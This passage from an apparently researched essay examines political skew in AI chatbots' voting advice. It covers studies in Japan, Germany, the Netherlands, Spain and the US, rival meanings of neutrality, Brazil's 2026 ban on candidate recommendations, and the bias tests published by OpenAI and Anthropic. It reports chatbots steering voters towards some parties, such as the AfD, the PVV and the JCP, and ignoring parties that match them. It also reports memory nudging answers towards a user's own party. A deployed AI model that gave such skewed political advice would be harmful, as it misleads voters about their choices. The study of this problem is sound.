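GPT-4o Mini and the older Grok also kept the pattern without search. The pattern weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so live search probably contributed there. Search cannot be the main cause in the other five models. The appendix calls the link between left-leaning opinions and the JCP a structural feature of the models, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract. Stanford FSI's summary makes a stronger claim than either, that accessible sources drive the results.

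The open website could still affect recommendations through training, because developers can collect text from an open site more easily. A simpler possibility is that decades of Japanese writing connect the JCP with Article 9. The party dates from 1922, and Reiwa only from 2019. Researchers could test the role of search by giving a model the same set of retrieved pages with and without those from the JCP's site. If the JCP's share of recommendations hardly changed, they could rule out live retrieval as the explanation. Testing the role of training would be much harder, because it would require training a model without those pages.

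### Germany and the proximity model

The Japanese study compares recommendations with the parties' positions on one issue at a time. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, used a stricter benchmark and data from real voters, 6,022 people who voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and answered a survey afterwards. Each person gave a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers uploaded these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 people and asked which party each person should vote for.

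They compared the result with a salience-weighted proximity model, which assumes that voters want the party closest to them and care more about distance on issues that matter to them:

congruence with party j = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂|x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + w₃|x₃ − z₃ⱼ|)

Here x₁ is the voter's position on issue 1, z₁ⱼ is the party's position and w₁ is the importance the voter gives the issue. The party positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey. Perfect agreement scores 0, and every disagreement lowers the score. The model recommends the party with the highest score.

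Gemini made the same choice as the proximity model for 68% of respondents. For just over half, it named a party closer to them than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it named a more distant one. The average improvement equalled moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. People with little interest in politics gained most. These gains reflect only three issues, and many people have good reasons for their vote that the survey questions did not cover.

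Gemini recommended some parties too often and others too rarely. It recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, compared with 19% or 20% for the proximity model (the paper gives both figures). It recommended Die Linke, the Left party, to fewer than 2%, compared with 5%, and hardly ever recommended BSW. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the proximity model had matched with the CDU/CSU or the Free Democrats, and most people it had matched with Die Linke were told to vote for the SPD. Gemini's errors therefore usually involved choosing another party on the same side of politics. When the researchers repeated the exercise, 15% of respondents got a different party, but each party's total was practically the same, so chance does not explain the skew.

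The paper is unclear about whether Gemini received respondents' actual votes. It lists the party each respondent had voted for among the columns of the data prepared for upload, but states elsewhere that Gemini received only preferences and priorities. If Gemini did receive the votes, they could have influenced its recommendations. It evidently did not just copy them, because its recommendation matched the actual vote for only about a third of respondents.

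### Two ways to get the wrong party

Atkinson and Saproza suggest several causes for the AfD's surplus, including the large amount of text about the party in the training data. They also suggest that Gemini may have used a different matching rule or placed the parties differently from the experts.

An alternative to proximity is the directional model, which the political scientists George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald proposed in 1989. It assumes that voters first choose a side on each issue and then prefer parties that take that side strongly. On a scale from 1 to 11, the middle is 6, so a simple version is:

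directional score for party j = w₁(x₁ − 6)(z₁ⱼ − 6) + w₂(x₂ − 6)(z₂ⱼ − 6) + w₃(x₃ − 6)(z₃ⱼ − 6)

Take a voter who cares mainly about restricting immigration, and two invented right-wing parties. High numbers stand for lower taxes, less immigration and growth before climate protection:

| | Taxes (importance 2) | Immigration (importance 5) | Climate (importance 3) | Proximity score | Directional score |
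|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 5 | 10 | 7 | | |
| Moderate party | 8 | 8 | 8 | −19 | 42 |
| Radical party | 9 | 11 | 11 | −25 | 109 |

For the same voter and parties, a chatbot would recommend the moderate party if it used the proximity model and the radical party if it used the directional model. But it could also recommend the radical party under the proximity model if it misplaced the moderate party. If it placed the moderate party at 6 on immigration instead of 8, that party's proximity score would fall to −29, below the radical party's.

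The results for Die Linke are evidence against a consistently directional rule. Such a rule favours parties with strong positions on both sides, so Die Linke should have gained at the SPD's expense, but the opposite happened. It is more likely that Gemini misplaced the parties, but the study did not collect Gemini's own estimates of their positions. Researchers could easily collect these estimates, put them into the proximity formula and see whether the AfD's share rises to 29%. The problem is Gemini's information about the parties if the share rises to that level, and how Gemini turns the information into advice if the share stays near 20%.

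This result would have been hard to predict from the German questionnaire studies, whatever its cause. In those studies, models' answers were closest to the positions of the SPD, the Greens and the Left, and furthest from those of the AfD. The studies tested different models, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows why testing a model's opinions is a poor substitute for testing its advice.

### The Netherlands, October 2025

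The Dutch data protection authority had found a similar concentration a year earlier, on both sides of politics. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, it compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. According to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), the authority warned that popular chatbots give a "highly distorted and polarised view" of politics.

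*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that either the far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GreenLeft–Labour came first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GreenLeft–Labour, and says chatbots recommended these two parties to voters who should have matched other parties on the right and left.

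The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats, the farmers' party BBB, the Protestant SGP or DENK first. They overlooked such parties even when a voter's positions matched the party's perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). This is stronger evidence of error than the two leading parties' shares, because the right recommendation for a voter who agrees fully with the Christian Democrats is obvious. Popularity alone does not explain the recommendations, since D66 won the most votes at the election but the chatbots seldom put it first.

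The authority did not accuse the developers of deliberate bias. According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the authority attributed the shortcomings to the way chatbots work. Little more can be learned about the cause from the test, because the authority compared only the final recommendations and did not vary the chatbots' sources or check where the chatbots placed the parties.

### Spain, January and November 2026

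Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports a study by the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights before the election of 29 November. The researchers asked six AI assistants 61 questions each in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, for a total of 1,464 queries. Of the answers, 10.2% recommended a party directly, 7.7% offered several parties according to the user's priorities, and the rest recommended none.

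Grok named a party in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%, while Claude, Gemini and Google's two search tools did so in fewer than 3%. The researchers counted 280 recommendations in the 149 answers that made one, since an answer could name more than one party:

| Party | Share of recommendations (%) |
|---|---|
| Socialists | 23.6 |
| Sumar (left) | 16.1 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 15.7 |
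| Vox (far right) | 10.4 |
| Podemos (left) | 7.5 |

The study has no benchmark for judging the apparent left-wing skew in these numbers. Its questions named a topic but not the voter's view of it, as in "which party handles immigration best?" A voter who wants open borders and one who wants closed borders would ask this in the same words, so a chatbot can't match a party to the voter's views. Its answer is therefore closer to an opinion about the parties than to the kind of advice tested in Germany.

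Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes an earlier test in January, in which the same team asked 61 questions. The Socialists led in all four languages, and Vox never received more than 6% of recommendations. ChatGPT named a party in 43.2% of its answers and Grok in 35.8%. The overall rates for the two months are not comparable, because the January test included Copilot and Perplexity instead of Claude and Google's search tools.

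Ferran Lalueza, one of the researchers, told Catalan News that the People's Party and Vox had gained recognition since January. Part of this may be because ChatGPT recommended parties less often. Each chatbot answered 244 questions, and between November and January the number of answers with a recommendation rose from about 87 to 99 for Grok and fell from 105 to 35 for ChatGPT. In November, nearly half of ChatGPT's recommendations went to the Socialists, compared with about a fifth of Grok's. If those proportions had stayed the same in January, and each answer counted once, the Socialists' share across the two chatbots would still have dropped from 36% to 28%. Lalueza agrees that Grok's larger role was significant but does not think it accounts for the whole shift.

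The Socialist lead may not have lasted. On 24 November, Carbonell (2026) reported in *La IA vira cap a la dreta* that the assistants leaned more towards the People's Party when they did recommend a party. The Socialists' earlier lead was small, at about 66 recommendations to 44, and the researchers had asked each question only once per language.

The chatbots also mentioned different parties depending on the language of the question. In January, they mentioned Republican Left of Catalonia and Junts more often when asked in Catalan, and Basque parties more often when asked in Basque. Much of this is sensible, since someone asking in Catalan can probably vote for Junts, unlike a voter in Seville. But it is a problem for someone in Barcelona who asks in Spanish and may never hear of a party that suits them. Stating the voter's province in the question, in every language, would show how much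 of the difference comes from the chatbots guessing where the voter lives.

### Why a left–right score does not predict the advice

The four tests found different favourites:

| Country | What the chatbot received | Benchmark | Parties named unusually often | Parties seldom named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | One opinion, or none | Parties' answers to a questionnaire | JCP, for most left-leaning opinions | Reiwa, Social Democrats |
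| Germany | Positions and priorities on three issues | Proximity model | AfD | Die Linke, BSW |
| Netherlands | A voter's positions | Two voting advice applications | PVV, GreenLeft–Labour | Christian Democrats, BBB, SGP, DENK |
| Spain | A topic without an opinion | None | Socialists lead, but no skew can be established | |

The chatbots did not favour left-wing parties everywhere, as a model with a fixed left-wing lean should. In Germany the surplus of recommendations went to the far right, while in Japan it went to the far left and appeared only once the voter had expressed a left-leaning opinion. The Dutch case shows most clearly how averages can mislead. Counting each PVV recommendation as +1 and each GreenLeft–Labour one as −1 gives a total near zero, which would make the chatbots look balanced even though they sent Christian Democratic voters to other parties.

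In the Japanese, German and Dutch results, chatbots recommended one party to voters who matched its neighbours. The models may associate an opinion with the party best known for it, such as opposition to immigration with the AfD or the PVV, and recommend that party without comparing all the others. Political scientists call this association issue ownership. The JCP's near-monopoly on Article 9 fits this explanation, but Die Linke does not, because it is well known for wanting more social spending and chatbots still recommended the SPD to voters who matched it. The explanation needs a direct test, for example with voters who share the AfD's view of immigration but disagree with the party about everything else.

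The tests differ so much in method that nobody can yet say how much of the variation comes from the countries. A common design would build voter profiles from each country's own voting advice application, give them to the same models on the same dates, and report a hit rate for every party:

hit rate of party j = voters matched to j by both chatbot and benchmark / all voters matched to j by the benchmark

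In the Dutch test, the Christian Democrats' hit rate must have been close to zero. The measure would also detect a chatbot that recommends every party the right number of times but to the wrong voters, an error that a comparison of total shares would miss.

### Answers that depend on the user's history

ChatGPT can draw on what a real user has told it in past conversations, which synthetic voters don't have. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured the effect of this memory with 160 American users in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same questions through each user's account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

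Two answers to the same question differ even when the settings do not, so the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

In the preliminary results, memory moved answers about 0.1 points towards the user's own party on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. One of these answers went to a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy. Without memory, ChatGPT had answered the same question neutrally.

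The average effect is small, and little can be inferred from it about countries with more parties. A chatbot might recommend the AfD instead of the CDU/CSU to a German whose earlier chats were about immigration, and a left-right rating could show this as only a slightly warmer answer about the right. An audit in such countries would need to record which party each answer favoured.

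## Whether one model can be neutral in every country

A chatbot that favours no party in Germany may favour one in Japan, because the two countries' parties hold different positions. Developers release much the same model in almost every country, and whether it can be neutral in all of them depends on what "neutral" means.

### Rival meanings of neutrality

People use the word in at least five ways, which need different data and count different parties:

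| Meaning | Data needed | Parties that count |
|---|---|---|
| Equal distance from the parties | Party positions on a common scale | Every party on the researcher's list, whatever its size |
| Closeness to the median voter | A voter survey, or party positions and vote shares | Parties in proportion to their votes |
| Equal quality of treatment | Matched requests from opposing sides, and a grader | The sides that the testers chose to pair |
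| A fair survey of views | The main views on each issue, with their support and evidence | Those above some threshold |
| Refusal to take sides | A rule for recognising political questions | None |

Equal distance from every party, which sounds like the simplest definition of neutrality, is usually impossible. On a single line, a model can be equally far from two parties but never from three with different positions. On two dimensions it can be equally far from three, but sometimes only at an absurd position. Suppose three parties have economic and cultural scores of (2, 2), (5, 4) and (8, 8). The only point equally far from all of them is (−3.5, 13.5), which is off both 0–10 scales and almost 13 points from every party. Two dimensions are generally not enough for four parties.

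The median voter has half the electorate on either side. A single scale always has a median, and tiny parties hardly affect it. But a large centre party can hold the median position, and a "neutral" model then agrees with that party on everything. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that moderate views are a political position too.

Neutrality can be defined as treating each side equally well, regardless of the model's own positions. A tester asks for one essay in favour of higher taxes and another in favour of lower ones, then compares their quality. This requires no zero point or voter survey, but someone has to choose which sides to compare. In Spain, comparing only the Socialists and the People's Party would leave out Vox, Sumar and the Catalan parties.

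These meanings of neutrality conflict. A model that refuses every political request treats all sides equally but never describes the range of views, while one that always gives the median voter's opinion takes a side each time it answers.

Researchers can also ask users whether a model's answers are slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a paper by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. User ratings are a useful measure of trust, but they depend on who the users are. British and American users could easily disagree about whether the same answer on public health care is slanted.

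### A model between two countries

Suppose two countries share a reliable left–right scale from 0 to 10. Country A has three equal-sized parties at 2, 4 and 6, and country B has three at 4, 7 and 9. If voters hold the same positions as their parties, the median is 4 in A and 7 in B. The table shows where a model would stand in each country:

| Model's position | Relative to A's median | Relative to B's median | Nearest party in A | Nearest party in B |
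|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | At the median | 3 to the left | Middle party | Left party |
| 5 | 1 to the right | 2 to the left | Middle and right tie | Left party |
| 5.5 | 1.5 to the right | 1.5 to the left | Right party | Left and middle tie |
| 7 | 3 to the right | At the median | Right party | Middle party |

A model at 5 gives the same answers in both countries, but it is right of centre in A and left of centre in B. At 5.5 it would be equally far from both centres, and any other position would put it farther from one of them. Even at 5.5, the party closest to it in A is the most right-wing one.

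A developer who wanted the smallest total error would have no reason to prefer 5.5, because the two errors add up to 3 anywhere from 4 to 7. If A had ten times as many users as B, minimising the total error over all users would put the model at 4, which is A's median and three points to the left of B's. A model trained on feedback from all of a company's users could drift towards the company's largest market in this way without anyone having decided that it should.

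One fixed position is exactly neutral in both countries only if their medians are equal. If a miss of up to t points is acceptable, the condition is:

highest median − lowest median ≤ 2t

Here the medians are 3 points apart, so t must be at least 1.5. A third country with a median of 3 would raise the minimum to 2, while one with a median of 5 would leave it unchanged. Adding countries can widen the range of medians but never narrow it. The errors in comparing economic scores between regions are mostly a fraction of a point, which is too small to remove a 3-point gap.

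Each further dimension adds another condition. Suppose a country's median has a 50% chance of being within the accepted distance of the model on any one axis, independently of other axes and countries. The chance that the model is acceptable everywhere is then:

chance = 0.5^(number of countries × number of axes)

For five countries, the chance is about 3% with one axis and 0.1% with two. Real countries resemble their neighbours, so the chance would fall more slowly as countries are added. With two axes, it also becomes doubtful that a median exists. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a position no majority would want to replace exists only when voters' views are unusually symmetrical.

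Medians also change over time. If A's right-wing party won 51% of the vote at the next election, the median would move from 4 to 6, even if no party had changed its programme. A model fixed at 4 would then be two points left of the median instead of neutral.

### Adapting answers to the country

Giving the model a different position in each country, 4 in A and 7 in B, removes both errors. Voting advice applications, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, are already designed for individual countries. Some adaptation is also necessary for accuracy, because "Should the top tax rate rise?" is a different question where the rate is 30% than where it is 55%.

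Localising a model causes problems when countries A and B differ in opinion but not in the relevant facts. The model would then recommend a policy in A and advise against it in B, perhaps citing the same research. Two colleagues who compared their answers across the border could reasonably conclude that the model just repeats local opinion. A model that follows the local median is of little help to someone who wants to know whether that position is right.

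The model also has to identify the country where the user votes. Spanish is an official language in about twenty countries, and an internet address shows a device's location, which may not be where its owner votes. A Turkish citizen in Berlin, for example, may be asking about an election in Turkey. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a user is from A. If it answers as though the user is from A, its expected error is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points, less than the 1.5 points of the fixed compromise. But three in ten such users get an answer that is 3 points off, twice the compromise's error. The model can avoid this risk in one sentence by asking the user or stating which country the answer assumes.

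A more serious objection is that some governments restrict competition between parties. If B's government banned the left-wing party at 4, the remaining parties would be at 7 and 9, and the midpoint between them is 8. A model that followed the legal parties would move a point to the right because of the ban. In a one-party state, it would adopt the ruling party's position. Localisation therefore needs some commitments that do not change with the party system, such as support for free elections.

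### Balanced summaries

A model can set out the main positions and the reasons for them instead of choosing one. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people in a free society will hold conflicting but reasonable views. This approach helps across borders because the rule can be the same everywhere while the content changes. A German user who asks about pensions gets the German parties' views and a Japanese user gets the Japanese parties' views, and the two answers don't contradict each other. If the user's country is unknown, the model can describe the arguments without attaching them to parties.

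Deciding what to leave out is difficult. Rawls kept "reasonable" vague, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. Party size gives a clearer but arbitrary threshold. In Germany's 2025 election, BSW fell just short of the 5% needed to enter parliament and the Free Democrats got a little over 4%, so a summary limited to parties that won seats would ignore more than 9% of voters. Dividing space among the parties is also a problem. Giving seven parties equal space makes the answer long and small parties look larger than they are, while dividing it in proportion to votes favours the parties that did best in the last election.

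Leaving out a party that is hostile to democracy would hide something voters need to know. A summary can include a party's plan to abolish the constitutional court, and what would follow, without presenting the plan as one more reasonable option. This treats the party differently from its rivals, and its supporters will call it bias. The alternative is to describe evenly even those proposals that would end the conditions that make neutrality possible.

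Factual disputes are the hardest case. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example of a question that their own selection rules handle badly. If a large party denies it, a summary balanced by party makes a settled matter look open. A localised answer would be worse, because the model would give different causes of global warming in different countries. The model should state that human activity is the main cause, and balance party views only on questions that parties can properly dispute, such as whether to have carbon taxes and who should pay them. It should report the range of findings when the evidence is mixed, as it is on whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs.

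Some parties make false claims more often than others, so an accurate model will contradict them more often. If a test counted every such contradiction as bias, a model could score as more neutral by being less accurate.

### Abstention

A model can refuse to take sides without knowing the user's country, and users can see that it has refused. The case for refusing is strongest when someone asks whom to vote for, since a mistake repeated to millions could affect an election. Without a common rule, models respond very differently. On the day of Ecuador's presidential run-off in April 2025, Curvale asked five models for a recommendation. Llama refused outright, while DeepSeek predicted the winner and recommended a strategic vote.

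Declining to answer political questions still has political effects. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favours the stronger side. In an election, voters have already heard of the governing party, so a chatbot's silence hurts a new party more. A model that discusses one party's scandals but declines to discuss another's is also biased, even if each answer is harmless by itself.

For Brazil's October 2026 elections, the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, the country's electoral court, barred companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending or prioritising candidates or parties, or giving opinions about them, even if the user asks. It issued the rule, *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), in March. Chatbots were still answering questions about the best candidate in April, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

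A Rio de Janeiro research institute tested seven chatbots before the rule took effect and again about two months afterwards. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the percentage of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0 | 100 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 91 |
| Gemini | 91 | 91 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 91 |
| Grok | 100 | 82 |
| Claude | 17 | 55 |
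| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 |
| Average | 66 | 78 |

The average rose after the ban only because of Meta AI, whose underlying model Meta had replaced in April. The new model answered election questions that the old one had blocked. Without Meta AI, the average fell from 77% to 74%. The May percentages are also consistent with only 11 answers per chatbot, so ChatGPT's rise probably amounts to one answer. The test shows that the rule had little visible effect by May, but it doesn't show that the rule backfired.

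It is hard for a chatbot to inform voters without ranking candidates. When asked to name Brazil's best presidential candidate, Claude declined to choose and then described the race from the polls, starting with Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro. In the absence of case law, ITS Rio treated any ranking as forbidden, whatever the criterion, though many people would call Claude's summary balanced. Listing candidates alphabetically would avoid an order of merit, but the chatbots also rarely mentioned minor candidates such as Samara Martins, and leaving someone out prioritises the others.

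In August, OpenAI told the court how it would comply. Its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) relies on several layers of safeguards rather than a single election filter. The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's worldwide description of how its models should behave, which is meant to make ChatGPT objective by default across languages and jurisdictions. The others include trained refusals, automatic detection and human review.

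Objectivity is a different standard from the Brazilian one. If a user wants longer prison sentences and asks which candidate proposes them, an objective answer might name one person, which could count as prioritising a candidate under the Brazilian standard. These OpenAI safeguards also do not cover content that third-party apps display inside ChatGPT, so a user could still see a ranking there. The May test took place before the plan, so it cannot show how well the plan worked.

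### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, for reasons that would apply even in a single country. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The political spectrum has no neutral point, and inaction helps the stronger side. Nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and its developers' intentions are hidden. There are also technical obstacles, since people with opinions produce and select the training data, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

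"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" proposes eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Four apply to single answers: refusing to answer, giving related information instead of a direct answer, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling an answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's own views, and publishing the system's leanings. The last is to have many models with different leanings, as there are newspapers with different leanings.

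Fisher and colleagues rate each method on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none satisfies all five. Treating all users alike satisfies four, more than any other method, but it leaves a model at 5 in both A and B. Offering a variety of models would not necessarily help in B either, since models at 1, 3 and 5 are diverse but all left of B's median. Publishing a system's leanings works better across countries. They suggest a "political nutrition label" with separate versions for different countries and languages, which could show the model's placement among each country's parties.

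Their own trial compared how four models handled political questions drawn largely from American sources. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several reasonable views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21% of answers and Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. GPT-4o, which came out best, also classified the answers, including its own. Two people checked a sample of 15 answers per data set, with 75% agreement, so the ranking is tentative.

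Critics of the claim that neutrality is impossible can accept most of its premises. Fisher and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, that neutrality of justification may be possible, meaning that the reasons given for an answer do not assume that one way of life is better than another. For example, a model could explain a ban on Sunday trading by shop workers' need for rest rather than by the truth of Christianity. This standard is much less demanding than equal distance from every party, and a model could meet it in many countries at once. It still requires people to accept values such as tolerance, and a party that wants religion to guide the law would object that the standard excludes its best arguments.

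We can often tell which of two models is more neutral without locating a neutral position on the political spectrum. For example, a model that writes campaign speeches for every party is more neutral than one that writes them for every party but one. This answers another objection, that if no neutral position exists, it is unclear what a better method is closer to.

The impossibility argument is therefore convincing about a model's positions but much weaker about its procedures. Even if no single position suits both country A and country B, a model could help supporters of all parties equally well in both.

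Some people doubt that models should even approximate neutrality. Users may prefer a model that shares their views, companies have a right to free speech, and long lists of opinions can overwhelm readers. These reasons are stronger support for letting users knowingly choose a slanted model than for giving one to users who haven't asked for it.

### The companies' tests

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, published tests of political bias in late 2025. The tests measure how a model treats political views rather than which positions it takes, and their questions come mainly from the United States.

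OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. OpenAI drew the topics from the main American parties' platforms and from cultural issues such as parenting. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The older model o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones.

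OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show political bias. It notes that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased under this estimate.

The evaluation began with American English and leaves out answers that use web search. OpenAI reports early signs that the five faults are consistent across regions and infers that its framework works globally, but it gives no figures for other countries. The inference is only partly right. A model can state its own opinion or cover one side too much in any language, but detecting one-sided coverage requires knowing what the sides are, and those in Japan can't be learned from a question about the costs of an open border with Mexico.

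Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines the goal as even-handedness, meaning equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing views. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories and jokes. In one pair, the requests concern Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The percentages of even-handed pairs were:

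| Model | Even-handed (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

The top four models are too close to rank, especially as Anthropic ran some models with their usual background instructions and others without. Anthropic also used its own model, Claude, to grade competitors. This is an obvious weakness, though GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of the samples, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair counts as fair treatment depends on whether one prefers models to abstain or to help both sides equally.

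Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluation focused on current American politics, did not assess other countries, tested only single replies, and gave every topic the same weight, however much voters care about it. It adds that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Claude's training also relies on American political terms. One of the traits Anthropic has used in training is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This gives little guidance in Australia, where the Liberals are the main centre-right party.

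Such a test needs more than translation to work in a multiparty country. A two-party system has only one pair of parties to compare, while a seven-party system has 21. Suppose a model serves six parties equally well and the seventh badly. It fails the six pairs that include the seventh party and passes the other 15, for a score of 71%. If the testers compared only the two largest parties, it could score 100%. A national version should therefore use the country's own parties and disputes, and report a result for every party.

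### Government rules

American federal rules cover only the models that the government buys. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. An unintended leaning would not break that rule, and companies can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's background instructions. The standard is therefore closer to a disclosure rule than to a requirement that models hold a particular position on an ideological scale.

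The order's example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", over which the American parties disagree. Other countries define dogma differently. The Brazilian resolution that bans chatbots from recommending candidates also requires parties to give Indigenous candidates a share of free broadcasting time in proportion to their numbers, as existing rules do for Black candidates. A model that treated such measures as dogma would be siding against Brazilian electoral law.

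The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into instructions for agencies and drops that example from its statement of the principle. Every new contract for a language model must include the two principles. Agencies that want more than the minimum information can ask for bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts. The memo says comparisons across several languages will be necessary "in some instances". These comparisons check only whether a model is consistent across languages, so a model at 5 in both A's language and B's would pass. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

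Agencies have begun to apply the rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) has issued guidance on them for its own purchasing. Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets sellers evaluate themselves and barely scrutinises existing contracts. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, published a second draft of a standard contract clause in June 2026 (Wiley, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Contractors, by contrast with Hickok, argue that the rules demand too much, because firms that only build on another company's model cannot guarantee its neutrality (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

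The four standards assume different countries as well as different meanings of neutrality:

| Standard | What it asks for | Country frame |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation | Few signs of five kinds of bias | American topics, in American English first |
| Anthropic's evaluation | Equal quality for opposing requests | Mainly American politics |
| US federal rules | Truthfulness, and no intentional hidden partisanship | American government purchases |
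| Brazil's election rule | No ranking, recommendation or opinion, even on request | Brazilian candidates and parties |

One model can meet all four, but the American rules treat adaptation to other countries with some suspicion. The budget office's memo lets agencies ask whether a developer changed a model to comply with any other government's regulations. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, the draft clause would go further and make contractors certify within 30 days whether anyone had configured the model to follow non-American laws or policies. A company that adjusted its model to obey Brazil's ban on voting advice would have to declare the change. The requirement does not forbid such changes, but it treats one country's neutrality rule as a possible source of bias in another.
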